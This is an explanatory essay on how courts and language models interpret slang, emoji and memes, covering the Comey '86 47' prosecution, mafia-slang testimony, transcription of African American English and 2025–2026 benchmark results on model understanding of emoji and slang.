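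Prosecutors say that the inconclusive results don't disprove anything. But they are trying to show that Comey would have picked up the meaning at work, which is less likely if the people around him rarely used the term that way. His lawyers want the warrant evidence excluded, partly because the agent who applied for the warrants did not mention the failed searches. Their argument goes further than Swanagan's in *Reed*, where the dispute was over a second possible meaning of the water-drops emoji, because the agent here allegedly knew of evidence against her own interpretation and left it out.

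The AI answers were less favourable to Comey than his lawyers suggest. The lawyers say that research by FBI agents showed any link between "86" and organised crime to be "an urban legend". In the passage that Parloff quotes, that phrase describes only the story about the term's origin. According to the AI tool, two slang dictionaries listed the violent meaning and crime writers had used "86" for "eliminate". Its output also included the fact that Merriam-Webster omits the violent meaning, but this is not independent evidence, since anyone could read that on Merriam-Webster's site.

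Two minutes before Comey posted the photo, his wife sent him a screenshot that defined "86" as getting rid of something or refusing service. Prosecutors note that the screenshot seemed to be cropped. It shows that the couple had thought about what "86" meant, but the definition in it was harmless. Unless investigators find that he also saw a violent definition, the screenshot supports his explanation more than the prosecutors'.

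Prosecutors also quote Comey's novel *FDR Drive*, which came out five days after the post. The novel follows the prosecution of a far-right podcaster whose fans attack the people he names. One character uses "get rid of" to mean "kill", so prosecutors argue that Comey knew even the milder definition of "86" could be a euphemism. His lawyers are right that the novel could not have influenced readers on 15 May, who had not seen it. It is still some evidence that Comey had thought about how a public figure can prompt violence without asking for it directly. But the novel does not contain the term "86", and people also say "get rid of the president" when they want him to lose an election.

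When his publishing agent told him he had gone viral, Comey replied, "Not my intention, but I'll be OK if it sells books". Even if he wanted publicity, a clever political joke would have got him some without a threat.

### The mobster and the retired judge

Gravano is the investigators' best source for the mafia meaning of "86", but published accounts make his evidence sound contradictory. The ABA Journal reports that he insisted "a gangster would never use that term", which sounds like a denial that it was mafia slang. In a longer passage from the defence filing, quoted by the radio station KJLH, he said mobsters avoided the term because they knew the police understood it. According to Parloff, Gravano said in one interview that "86" was mafia slang for killing, and in another that it generally means "get rid of" but to a gangster means "to kill".

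These accounts are compatible if Gravano meant that mobsters knew the term but kept it away from the police. Gravano is apparently also the unnamed "former mob boss" in the government's response who said there was "no way" Comey did not know the meaning. His explanation accounts for the term's absence from the transcripts, but it creates a new problem for prosecutors, because Comey would have had fewer chances to hear the term if mobsters avoided it around law enforcement. And if every officer knew what it meant, the agent who had worked on the *Gambino* case should have known too.

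Gravano also recommended that the government consult John Gleeson, a former mafia prosecutor and federal judge, whom he called "brilliant". Gleeson volunteered to help the defence instead. He had tried 13 mafia-related cases and listened to many hours of secret recordings, and he said he had never come across a mobster using "86" in any sense. They usually said "whack" and sometimes "clip". He called the government's claim "preposterous".

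Gleeson's evidence is stronger than a search of court transcripts because it includes recordings from microphones hidden where mobsters thought they could speak freely. Gravano's explanation doesn't work as well for those recordings. Still, Gleeson heard only conversations that investigators recorded, mostly in New York. He can testify that the usage was rare or absent among the mobsters he studied, but not that Comey never came across it in a film or a newspaper. Gravano has admitted to bribing a juror and to involvement in 19 murders, and one of the *Gambino* agents warned the FBI about his reliability. These are reasons to look for other evidence, though a criminal may know criminal slang better than an honest witness does.

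### Witnesses who translate slang

In most slang cases the expert is a police officer. An officer who has listened to hundreds of drug calls may know that one network uses "tickets" to mean cocaine. But officers hear a selected group of speakers, and someone who listens only to suspected dealers has no good way to estimate how often innocent people use a word the way dealers do.

The risk is greater if the expert also investigated the defendant. He already believes that the calls are about drugs, so he may interpret an unfamiliar word as drug code just because it appears in a suspicious call. Jurors may mistake his interpretation for specialist knowledge when he has only guessed from context, which they could do themselves. In *United States v. Dukagjini* (2003), the Second Circuit found that a drug agent had gone beyond his expertise in this way, though it upheld the convictions. In *United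 States v. Garcia* (2014), the Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial partly because an FBI agent had mixed decoding with her knowledge of the investigation. A court can reduce the problem by asking where else the expert has heard the word and what later events confirmed its meaning.

A linguist can check a claimed meaning against examples from many speakers and explain how age, place and topic affect it. The examples are most useful when they come from people like the sender, at about the same time. A study of teenagers in Atlanta in 2025 may be little help in interpreting a man in Chicago who learned his slang in 1995. Even with excellent examples, a linguist has no special knowledge of what a particular person was thinking. For that reason, the court in the Charlottesville trial allowed experts to describe a movement's double-speak but not to say what any defendant had intended.

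### Dictionaries and searches of large text collections

Dictionary editors list meanings, usually without saying how common each one is. Editors of slang dictionaries look for unusual meanings, so a reader of *Cassell's* could easily overestimate how often people use "86" for killing. Editors of general dictionaries wait until a meaning has spread before adding it, and by then teenagers may have stopped using it.

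Urban Dictionary, a website where anyone can submit a definition and others can vote on it, often defines slang missing from published dictionaries. A Wisconsin appeals court cited it in 2013 for "jack", meaning to steal. But its entries may be jokes, insults or one group's private usage, and votes for a definition that visitors liked don't establish what speakers meant. After a case makes the news, people on either side can write new definitions, so a lawyer should check the date of an entry.

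With a large enough collection of texts, researchers can count how often a word is used in each sense instead of just listing the senses. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court searched newspaper databases to help decide whether a person "carries" a gun that is in his car. Linguists now use collections such as the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which has more than a billion words from fiction, newspapers, television, websites and other sources. They can read each example in context, and the other side can repeat the search.

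The results depend on what is in the collection. Newspapers contain little of the language friends use in text messages, and even less of the language drug dealers use. A meaning may also be rare because people seldom mention the thing it describes. If a search found 1,000 uses of "86" and 980 were about food, this might mean only that people write about restaurants running out of a dish more often than they write about killing someone. A better search would look for "86" followed by a person's name or, in Comey's case, by a president's number. The Amazon listings come close to that.

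### Rap lyrics as evidence of vocabulary

Prosecutors sometimes use a defendant's own lyrics to show that he knew a term. In *United States v. Foster* (1991), police at a Chicago railway station found cocaine and PCP in a man's luggage. He said he did not know what he was carrying. The Seventh Circuit allowed the jury to see a rap verse from his notebook that mentioned selling drugs by the "key", short for kilogram. The court reasoned that the verse's author evidently knew something about drug dealing and its code words, though the verse was not a confession.

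The reasoning works best when the only question is whether the defendant knew a word. It is weaker if thousands of listeners have learned the word from popular songs, because knowing it is then little evidence that someone is a dealer rather than a fan. Jurors may also treat a violent or boastful verse as autobiography even if the judge tells them not to. In *State v. Skinner* (2014), prosecutors read the jury 13 pages of the defendant's violent lyrics. New Jersey's highest court ordered a new trial, observing that nobody would presume Bob Marley had shot a sheriff because he wrote a song about it.

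The prosecutors are using Comey's novel much as prosecutors in other cases have used rap lyrics, to show the jury how he understands words. The novel is weaker evidence than the verse in *Foster*, because that verse contained the slang itself.

### Judges and chatbots

The FBI agents asked chatbots about slang during an investigation, and some judges have used them to help interpret legal texts. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), a case about whether an insurance policy covered a landscaper who had installed an in-ground trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit asked ChatGPT whether this was "landscaping". The reply was that it could be. The court decided the case on other grounds, but Newsom suggested in a separate opinion that judges might use such tools alongside dictionaries, because models are trained on enormous amounts of everyday writing.

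He tried a more careful test a few months later in *United States v. Deleon*. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the sentencing rules provided for a longer sentence if he had "physically restrained" his victim. Newsom asked three models for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each. The 30 answers varied in wording but gave broadly the same meaning, which involved limiting someone's movement by bodily force or some device. He thought models might be especially useful for phrases, since dictionaries usually define one word at a time. "86 47" is one such phrase, and looking up each number separately explains it poorly.

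Newsom also acknowledged that models can invent facts, that they may miss how people speak offline, and that lawyers could try different questions until they got the answer they wanted. In *Artificial Meaning?*, Thomas Lee, a former justice of the Utah Supreme Court, and the linguist Jesse Egbert go further, objecting that a chatbot gives a conclusion without the examples behind it, so the other side cannot check how it got there. Lee has long promoted searches of text collections as an alternative, but the objection is sound. A judge who sees 200 uses of a phrase can dispute how a researcher classified them, but she has no such evidence to examine when a chatbot says that a meaning is "uncommon".

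Repeating one question, as Newsom did, tests only some of the ways an answer can vary. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Abhishek Purushothama, Brandon Waldon, Nathan Schneider and a colleague gave models scenarios about insurance coverage and found that changing the form of the question could lead the same model to a very different conclusion. The models' answers also correlated only weakly to moderately with people's judgments, and the correlation varied widely with the model and the form of the question. Newer models may do better, but getting the same answer to one question ten times would still not show that the answer is right.

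The agents' question about "86" is a good example. They asked whether anyone had *ever* used it to describe killing, and one example in a crime novel is enough for a truthful "yes". If they had asked what "86 47" meant on a T-shirt, they would probably have got a very different answer that was also truthful. They also asked a year after Comey's post had prompted many articles about the violent meaning. A model that searches the web would find those articles and might report that meaning as established because the prosecution had made it famous.

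### From a common meaning to one sender's meaning

A criminal court has to decide what the sender meant on one occasion (speaker meaning), and even a perfect measure of ordinary meaning would not establish that. Ordinary meaning matters for a statute or an insurance policy because many people who never met its drafters have to rely on it. If a mob boss texts a hired killer "86 him tonight", the message is not harmless just because nearly everyone else uses "86" for menus. The entry in *Cassell's* also does not turn the same words into a murder plot when a restaurant manager sends them about a drunk customer.

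A court therefore needs evidence that connects a meaning to the sender. The sender's own earlier messages are usually the best evidence, as the earlier wheat contracts were in the flax case. If investigators had found a message in which Comey used "86" to mean "kill", it would be stronger evidence of what he meant than all the dictionary definitions in the case.

Proof that a sender knew a word's rare meaning is useful but easy to overrate, because a person who knows two meanings usually intends the common one. Such knowledge matters more for recklessness, but a sender can know that a slang dictionary lists "kill" as a meaning of "86" without expecting readers to think of it. Someone who had seen "86 47" on protest signs and T-shirts, for example, could know the violent meaning and still expect readers to see only a political slogan.

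## How far generations and cultures read the same signal differently

The meaning a sender can expect a message to convey depends on who reads it. Journalists sometimes describe emoji as a generational code, in which a 60-year-old reads a smile as friendly and her granddaughter reads it as hostile. Researchers have found some differences of this kind, but they have also found that people in the same country often interpret the same picture differently.

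### Two people looking at one picture

Miller, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues (2016), in *"Blissfully happy" or "ready to fight"*, studied 22 popular emoji of faces and people, each in five versions, from Apple, Google, Microsoft, Samsung and LG. They asked 304 people in the United States to rate 15 pictures each, from −5 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive). When two people rated the same picture, they disagreed a quarter of the time about whether it was positive, neutral or negative. People disagreed most about Microsoft's open-mouthed smile with tightly closed eyes, which 54% rated positive and 44% negative. They disagreed least about Apple's sleeping face, which 79% rated zero and all but one of the other raters placed within a point of zero.

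Carelessness probably does not explain much of this. The researchers showed every participant the same heart emoji at the start and end, and kept only people whose two ratings were within a point of each other. But a heart is easy to interpret, and people may be less consistent when rating a smirk.

Differences between companies' drawings usually added little to the disagreement. Two people's ratings differed by 1.86 points on average when they saw the same version of an emoji, and by 2.03 when they saw different versions, so most of the disagreement would remain if every phone showed the same picture. For a few emoji, the drawing made a much larger difference. Participants described Google's "grinning face with smiling eyes" as "blissfully happy" and Apple's as "ready to fight", and ratings of Apple's version differed from ratings of the others by more than 4.7 points. In a dispute over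 that emoji, it would matter a great deal which phones the two people had. Those were the designs of 2015, and companies have redrawn many emoji since.

Participants saw the emoji without any text. In *Understanding Emoji Ambiguity in Context*, Miller, Kluver and colleagues tested whether surrounding text reduces disagreement about an emoji's meaning, and found about as much disagreement with it as without it. A court usually has more context than one sentence.

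### Age, country and gender

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in emoji comprehension*, showed 24 emoji faces to 270 English and 253 Chinese adults, who chose one of six emotions for each. The groups differed most on sad faces. English participants chose "sad" at least 91% of the time for every company's version, while Chinese participants chose it between 56% and 62% of the time. Both groups recognised at least 90% of the happy faces.

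The English participants did better with some designs, but the Chinese participants scored higher for surprise, anger and disgust on faces from WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. This may mean that people learn to read particular drawing styles, though the experiment was not designed to test that.

Older participants did worse on four of the six emotions. For angry faces, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, which would put a 65-year-old about 24 points below a 25-year-old. Yet age and familiarity with the emoji together explained only 5% of the variation in answers about angry faces, and no more than about 7% for any emotion, so a person's age is a poor guide to any one answer. For a court, evidence that "young people" use a symbol in a certain way is therefore weak evidence of what one young person meant.

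Gender is an even less useful guide to how people read emoji. In Chen's experiment, women were 2 to 5 points more accurate on four of the emotions. Dalle Nogare, Cerri and Proverbio (2023), in *Emojis Are Comprehended Better than Facial Expressions, by Male Participants*, found the opposite among 96 university students. Herring and Dainas, in *Gender and Age Influences on Interpretation of Emoji Functions*, surveyed 519 people and found that women and men generally interpreted emoji alike.

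### Thumbs, smiles and skulls

In *Benign or Toxic?*, Zhukova and Herring (2024) looked for generational differences in how people read messages that might be hostile. In early 2023 they asked 273 people in the United States to rate messages for friendliness, playfulness, sarcasm, passive-aggression, offensiveness and threat. Each message combined one of four emoji with "Meet me at the park at 6pm" or "You're going to regret that". Some also had a cheerful opening or ended with the word "fool".

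The table shows their results alongside two splits that people often mention but the survey did not test. Here, Gen Z means people born from 1997 to 2005, and baby boomers means those born from 1946 to 1964.

| Emoji | Reported difference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Gen Z find it less friendly; boomers find it friendlier and less sarcastic | Fair: Zhukova and Herring measured it, in one survey |
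| Smiling face with smiling eyes | Gen Z find it more passive-aggressive, though all generations rate it as friendly | Fair: the same survey |
| Fire | Gen Z find it friendlier; boomers find it more threatening | Fair: the same survey |
| Slightly smiling face | Younger people find it fake or cold | Weak: press reports and a dictionary website's guide |
| Skull | Younger people mean "I'm dead" from laughing; older people see death or danger | Weak: mostly anecdotes |

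Zhukova and Herring's study is among the better evidence, but they recruited people through social media and university mailing lists, and only 38 participants were boomers. Each person rated six of the 24 messages, so each message had only about ten boomer ratings. They also made dozens of comparisons, a few of which would look significant by chance. The thumbs-up result is more convincing than most because its friendliness ratings fell steadily from the oldest generation to the youngest. But a reader who finds a thumbs-up cold may still take it as a yes, so the difference matters less in a contract dispute like Achter's than in a complaint about a rude colleague.

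Better evidence of a generational split over a smile comes from China, though it concerns a different, round-eyed emoji. Zhukova and Herring cite a 2018 study by An and colleagues, in which users aged 16 to 25 saw that smile as negative or neutral and users over 36 associated it with positive feelings. In a 2022 study by Cui, younger participants were more likely to see sarcasm in the smile when the sender was also young, while older participants tended to see it as positive whoever sent it. A grandmother may therefore miss the sarcasm in her grandson's smile even though he understands hers. *Is there an intergenerational discrepancy in the comprehension and aesthetic preference*, a study of WeChat users, found that older people often read some other emoji as "goodbye", while younger people read them as speechlessness or even the end of a friendship.

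In the American survey, the words strongly affected how people took the message. Respondents found "You're going to regret that" more threatening than the invitation to the park. They also found messages more threatening when they imagined a stranger had sent them. They mostly took the invitation as friendly and playful, even with a bomb emoji. Zhukova and Herring had based the invitation on a real post by a 12-year-old in Virginia, who wrote "meet me in the library Tuesday" with gun, knife and bomb emoji. She was charged with threatening her school, which had much more reason to worry than respondents imagining an ordinary park.

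### When the transcript is wrong

The people in these surveys saw the message itself, but in court, judges and jurors often work from what someone else has written down. In *Testifying While Black* (2019), Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues tested how accurately court reporters in Philadelphia transcribe African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar and pronunciation. Court reporters' transcripts become the official record that lawyers and appeal judges rely on.

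Nine native speakers of the dialect recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. Twenty-seven court reporters, a third of the city's official pool, heard each sentence twice and then had ten seconds to finish writing it down. Their certification requires at least 95% accuracy, but they got 82.9% of the words and 59.5% of the sentences right. In 31% of the transcriptions, the errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where it happened. In one example from Jones and Kalbfeld's account of the experiment, "He a delivery man" became "he's Larry, man". Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones.

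The account includes no comparison with standard English under the same conditions, so it is unclear how many of the errors were due to the dialect. Isolated sentences are harder to follow than testimony in a case the reporter knows something about. But the recordings were clearer than most courtroom speech, and reporters in court do not automatically hear everything twice. They may ask a witness to repeat something, although Jones and Kalbfeld say courts strongly discourage this in practice.

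The researchers also asked the reporters to paraphrase each sentence in standard English. The reporters paraphrased about a third of the sentences correctly, or under a quarter according to another figure in the same account. Some wrote down every word correctly and still misunderstood the sentence. Jones and Kalbfeld describe a judge who made this mistake too, saying that nobody could tell the tense of "he finna shoot me". "Finna" means "about to", and speakers of the dialect can drop "is" but not "was", so the sentence means that he *is* about to shoot.

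A Louisiana case became famous in 2017 for a missing comma. Detectives were interviewing Warren Demesme about alleged sexual misconduct with minors when he said that, if they thought he did it, "why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". "Dog", often spelled "dawg", is a way of addressing someone, like "man". Police must stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for a lawyer, and Demesme argued that the detectives should have done so. Rankin (2017) reports in *Suspect asks for 'lawyer dog'* that the state's supreme court voted six to one not to hear his appeal.

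The court gave no reasons, according to the ABA Journal's *Did suspect ask for a 'lawyer dog' or a 'lawyer, dawg'?*, but Justice Scott Crichton gave his own in his concurrence in *State of Louisiana v. Warren Demesme*. He called Demesme's words an "ambiguous and equivocal reference to a 'lawyer dog'". He also relied on the "if" at the start of the request, and on a US Supreme Court case in which "maybe I should talk to a lawyer" was too vague. Jones and Kalbfeld therefore overstate what Crichton wrote when they say Demesme did not get a lawyer "because there are no dogs who are lawyers".

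The "if" is the better argument, though not a strong one, because detectives who interview a man twice about an allegation give him good reason to think they suspect him. The "dog" should not have counted at all, because Crichton's test was what "a reasonable police officer" would have understood, and the officers heard Demesme speak rather than reading a transcript in which the typist had decided whether to put a comma before "dog".

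### Symbols that never reach the reader

Emoji and emoticons can disappear from the evidence when messages are read aloud. In January 2015 Ross Ulbricht went on trial in New York for running Silk Road, an online black market. A prosecutor read the jury a post that said "I'm so excited and anxious for our future, I could burst", but did not mention the smiley at the end. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Amid trial over Silk Road, a debate over emojis* reports that Ulbricht's lawyer, Joshua Dratel, objected. He had already asked for jurors to see all online messages instead of hearing them, because reading aloud cannot reliably convey emoticons or spellings like "soooo" and may add emphasis that is not in the text.

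Prosecutors answered that lawyers routinely read wiretapped calls aloud. But people in a chat convey tone through what they type rather than how they sound. Judge Katherine Forrest let prosecutors read the messages aloud but told jurors to read them too and note the emoticons. Prosecutors then began mentioning the symbols. The smiley added little to a sentence that was already about excitement, but leaving one out of a sarcastic message could reverse its meaning.

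Judges also leave symbols out. In *Gonzalez v. Texas* (2017), the court did not reproduce the emoji because neither side had relied on them, as Goldman notes in *Displaying Emoji Evidence in Judicial Opinions*. That is reasonable, but later readers cannot check whether both sides missed something. In *Murgia v. Commonwealth*, from the same year, the majority left out the emoji and the dissent included them. Holbrook cites a federal opinion that quotes an Instagram post as "they welcomed me home like it was 88 [emojis]", and points out that the welcome would sound quite different with a bomb than with a heart.

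A legal database may fail to display an emoji or emoticon even when the judge printed it in the opinion. In 2019 the law librarian Jennifer Behrens checked seven databases for 19 court opinions and seven articles that contained these symbols. In *Unknown Symbols*, she reports that no database displayed every emoji properly, and that one displayed none of the emoji in court opinions. Emoticons did better, but *Legal Research Services Are Struggling With Emojis and Emoticons* (Goldman, 2019) reports that Lexis turned the P in one ":P" into a paragraph sign. The Michigan court in *Ghanam v. Does* had concluded from the same emoticon that a comment was a joke. Goldman advises checking the original PDF. Holbrook recommends that lawyers and police use a screenshot or, if they can't, the emoji's full Unicode name and code, because "smiley face" could describe dozens of different emoji.

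### Whose understanding should a court adopt?

If readers disagree even about an accurate copy of a message, a court has to decide whose reading counts. Suppose a 16-year-old posts "gym tomorrow, nobody survives" with fire and skull emoji. The 60 classmates who follow his account know there is a basketball tournament the next day. A parent sends a screenshot to the police, and a 50-year-old officer who has never heard of the tournament opens it.

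If the court asks how the general public would read the message, the boy might well lose, because most adults who saw only the screenshot would probably be alarmed. This standard has the advantage of applying equally to everyone, and a sender can't escape it by claiming a private code. But Miller's participants often disagreed, so the public may not share one reading, and jurors may assume that everyone reads the message as they do. The standard can also miss real threats. If the boy had told classmates that "gym" was where he would attack someone, outsiders might see only a boast about basketball.

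One standard is how the intended audience would read the post. The boy's classmates would probably read it as a boast, which is what he expected. This standard fits ordinary communication best, because people choose their words and emoji for readers they think will understand them. It is also close to what the Saskatchewan courts did when they read Achter's thumbs-up from the grain buyer's position. But it can be hard to decide who the audience was. Comey's lawyers, for example, say he was addressing the general public. Classmates can also disagree with one another, so a court should hear from several of them and not only from the boy's best friend.

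What the boy meant and knew matters most in deciding whether he deserves punishment. But when the screenshot arrives, the officer cannot know what the boy was thinking. A standard based on the sender's intent also ignores how a frightened classmate understood the post, even if her fear was reasonable.

The officer's reading should not settle what the post meant, because the boy was not writing to him. In *Demesme*, by contrast, the suspect was speaking to the police and needed them to understand him. The officer's alarm is still a good reason to call the school and ask what is happening in the gym.

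*Counterman* already makes the sender's state of mind a separate question in threat cases. The best standard for what the message conveyed is probably the intended audience's understanding, or the general public's if the sender was addressing the public. A court would then acquit the boy if his classmates understood that he was boasting, but could convict him if he knew that one of them would take the message as a threat.

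### Test questions without one right answer

People who write tests for language models also choose whose reading counts as correct, often without saying so. A typical test shows the model a message, asks what the emoji means and compares the reply with an answer key. If the question does not say who sent the message to whom, there may be no single right answer. "Is this thumbs-up friendly?" could have one answer for a retired couple and another for two students.

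Chen and colleagues scored all their human participants against one key, so anyone who followed a different convention lost marks. They acknowledge that Chinese participants may have scored lower because they use some of the emoji differently, for example a happy face for sarcasm. A model that had learned the Chinese usage would lose the same marks.

Scoring a model against the majority's answer does not remove the disagreement among readers. If an emoji has two readings and two randomly chosen readers disagree a quarter of the time, about 85% of readers must favor the more common one. A model that always gave that answer would score 100% and still contradict about 15% of readers. If those readers were mostly from one age group or country, the perfect score would hide that the model regularly misread that group.

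Some answers are wrong even when readers disagree. A model that labeled Apple's sleeping face furious would be wrong, since hardly anyone in Miller's survey saw strong feeling in it. Researchers can also test a model on questions with checkable answers, such as how most of the boy's classmates would read his post. Or they can ask it for probabilities. If 60% of readers find a thumbs-up friendly and 40% find it cold, a model that gives those proportions is more accurate than one that gives a 100% probability to friendly.

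## How accurately language models read emoji, slang and memes

The best models tested in 2026 can explain most English-language memes and usually recognise a new slang meaning in a sentence. They do worse with rare expressions, the in-jokes of small communities and some languages. A model's score also depends on how researchers set the questions and decided which answers were right.

### Where a model gets its meanings

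A language model learns mostly by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Emoji are characters in that text, so a model learns them much as it learns words, from what people write around them. If people often type a skull emoji after "lmao", the model learns to associate the skull with laughter. The text also includes explanations, for example in slang dictionaries and articles about what teenagers mean. Models that can read images learn about memes from online pictures with captions and comments.

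The surrounding conversation helps a language model choose between the meanings it has learned for an expression. A skull emoji probably means laughter after a joke and poison after "don't drink that". Some chatbots can also search the web for an expression.

Language models are least accurate on new, rare and group-specific uses. Meanings that arose after a model's training data ends aren't in that data. Rare meanings may be there, but with so few examples that a model can mistake them for common ones. For example, it could read a violent use of "86" in the restaurant sense. Much group slang stays in private chats, which are unlikely to appear in training data or web search results.

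*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that models have trouble with words that are rare, as well as words that are new. It tested nine models on 1,785 Korean words that had entered the news since 2020, such as a blend of "hotel" and "vacance" for a holiday spent at a local hotel. On most tasks the models averaged between 30 and 50 points out of 100. Most of the models came out between 2024 and 2026, after many of the words had appeared, so old training data can't fully explain the low scores. Some tasks, such as assigning a word to one of 43 specialist fields, were harder than understanding it in a sentence. But the list also left out expressions that only one group uses, which would probably have been harder than the words tested.

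### One emoji in two contexts

*EMODIS* (Huang, Yu and Yi, 2026) tested whether models use context to decide what an emoji means. Each of its 1,000 items has a sentence containing an ambiguous emoji, a question about it, and two short contexts that lead to different answers. The model sees one context at a time and has to reply in a word or short phrase, with no options to choose from.

In one item, a woman posts a bomb emoji after an announcement. The right answer is "shocking news" in the first context, where the news was shocking and unexpected, and a literal bomb in the second, where people were discussing military action. GPT-4 marks each reply "right" or "wrong" against the answer key.

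Suppose a model replies "shocking news" both times. One of its two answers is right, so it scores 50% on single answers but zero for the pair. A model that replies "shocking news" and then "a real bomb" scores 100% on both measures. The pair score is more informative because a model that ignored the context could still get half of the single answers right.

| | Both answers right (%) | Single answers right (%) | Both right, questions about tone (%) |
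|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.5 | 90.6 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4 | 58.8 | 75.2 | 54.2 |
| Ernie Bot 4.0 | 52.5 | 71.8 | 44.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 48.0 | 68.2 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.7 | 58.5 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 34.7 | 58.1 | 24.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 27.5 | 51.7 | 22.6 |
| Qwen-7B | 26.5 | 51.6 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 21.3 | 49.8 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 13.5 | 38.2 | 11.9 |

GPT-4 scored about 30 points lower than people on pairs. The gap was widest on questions about tone, such as whether a gesture shows sincere acceptance or dismissal.

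Newer models have now superseded all nine. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and Google and DeepSeek have replaced Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The scores show what earlier models could do, so quoting them as the ability of a current chatbot would be misleading.

Surprisingly, GPT-4 beat the newer Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4 also marked the answers and might have favoured its own wording, so Huang and colleagues had people mark a random sample. The people gave GPT-4 a pair score of 60.1%, slightly higher than the 59.6% it gave itself. They agreed with GPT-4's marking on 98.5% of its own answers and 90.5% of LLaMA-7B's. Requiring a very short reply may have lowered the scores of models that do better when they can reason first.

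The check is limited because the people and GPT-4 both compared replies with the same answer key, so either would mark a sensible reading wrong if the researchers had not thought of it. People's own score of 88.5% suggests that this did not happen often.

For most models, the gap between the two main scores is close to what random errors would produce, so it does not establish Huang and colleagues' further claim that models fail to change their answer when the context changes. GPT-4 got 75.2% of single answers right. If its errors were spread at random, it would get both answers right in about 57% of pairs (0.752 × 0.752), close to its actual 58.8%. Most of the other models are also within about three points of the figure calculated this way.

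A small comparison of three emoji gives better evidence that models default to one meaning of an emoji. Of the 22 questions about the performing arts emoji, 11 called for a literal answer and 11 for a figurative one. Ernie Bot gave a literal answer once and GPT-4 nine times. LLaMA-7B gave a literal answer to only 2 of the 34 questions about the red lantern emoji, although 17 called for one.

Neither answer to the bomb question is "a threat", the meaning that would worry a school. A model could answer the whole item correctly and still misjudge the post by the 12-year-old in Virginia, which contained gun, knife and bomb emoji and invited people to the library.

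### The slang of 12-year-olds

Huang and colleagues made up their sentences, but *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested slang in content moderation with 100 expressions that young people were already using. Generation Alpha means people born from 2010 to 2024, and Mehta was at middle school in California. The researchers collected the expressions from gaming, social media and video platforms and discussed them with 24 young people aged 11 to 14.

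Many of the expressions can be friendly or cruel. "Let him cook" can encourage a talented player or mock a bad one. "Is it acoustic" sounds like a question about music, but young people use it to mock someone as autistic.

Mehta and Giunchiglia tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 on what each expression means, how its meaning changes with the platform, and what harm it could do. They also tested the 24 young people, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators.

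| | Basic meaning (%) | Change with context (%) | Possible harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| Claude | 68.1 | 56.2 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4 | 64.2 | 52.3 | 38.4 |
| Moderators | 72.0 | 45.0 | 38.0 |
| Gemini | 62.4 | 48.7 | 36.2 |
| Parents | 68.0 | 42.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3 | 58.3 | 42.1 | 32.5 |

The models did about as well as the adult moderators whose job is to protect these children. Three of the four models beat the moderators on context, and two narrowly beat them on harm. The models were much better at detecting open hostility than masked hostility. Claude, for example, detected 75.8% of direct risks but only 48.9% of masked ones.

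The young people's lead is probably real, but it may be smaller than the table shows. Young people validated the interpretations used as the answer key, so their scores partly measure agreement within their own age group. The young people tested also saw screenshots from the platforms, whereas the parents and moderators filled in a questionnaire.

The test gave the models only the expression, which makes it a poor test of moderation, because nobody can tell whether "let him cook" is mockery without seeing what came before it. A better test would give models whole conversations and count how often they flag harmless ones.

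These models are also out of date, and the study does not give the exact versions of Claude or Gemini. Terms it tested, such as "skibidi" and "rizz", have since appeared in many articles, so newer models have probably been trained on explanations of them. A model that now scores well on the same list might still do badly on slang that children have only recently started using.

### Slang tests from 2026

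Older slang tests have the same problem. *CIBuzzBench* (2026), a test of Chinese buzzwords, cites two from 2024, SLANG and OpenSub-Slang, as evidence that such expressions are hard for models because their meanings shift with time and community. That reason still holds, but the scores come from models available in 2024.

*CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese internet expressions. Some are puns on numbers, such as "886", which sounds like "bye-bye" when read aloud. Others are old words with new meanings, such as "fish farming" for keeping several romantic prospects at once. The Chinese model Kimi-K2.5 defined 67.7% of the expressions correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 defined 50.9%. Most models scored below 40%.

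Defining the expressions was hard because the models received each one without a surrounding sentence and could not use their step-by-step reasoning mode. They did much better when given examples of use. For old words with new meanings, Zhao and colleagues also gave the models four sentences and asked which one used the new meaning. GPT-5.1 chose correctly 96.5% of the time, although it could define only 54.9% of the same group of words.

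A model could sometimes succeed at this without knowing the slang, for example by picking the one sentence about dating when the other three are about ponds. But people use the same kind of clue when they meet an unfamiliar expression, and a chatbot normally sees slang in a sentence. Like Huang and colleagues' emoji test, the task requires a model to use context to tell a literal meaning from another one. GPT-5.1's score is therefore a reason to doubt that current models still have GPT-4's trouble with emoji, though only rerunning the emoji test could settle it.

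Another test used 1,058 expressions that GPT-5.1, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had all failed to define. Putting a few examples in the prompt fixed many of these failures, but some errors remained even with three examples.

*Far Out* (2026), which tested models on Australian and Indian English slang, found a similar contrast. No model averaged more than 13% accuracy when it had to supply the missing slang term in a sentence, but averages reached 80% when models could choose from a list. The low figure mostly reflects how well models write slang, not how well they understand it, and several terms might fit the same gap. The higher figure is more relevant to whether a chatbot will understand an Australian user, although a real message doesn't come with a list of possible meanings.

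### Irony

Irony is harder to test than slang because the same emoji can be sincere in one post and ironic in the next. *Irony in Emojis* (Zheng, Lyu and Luo, 2025) compared GPT-4o's irony ratings for 82 emoji with those of Chinese social media users. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's average rating was 2.21 and the users' was 1.73. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated (0.28, where 1 means the same ranking).

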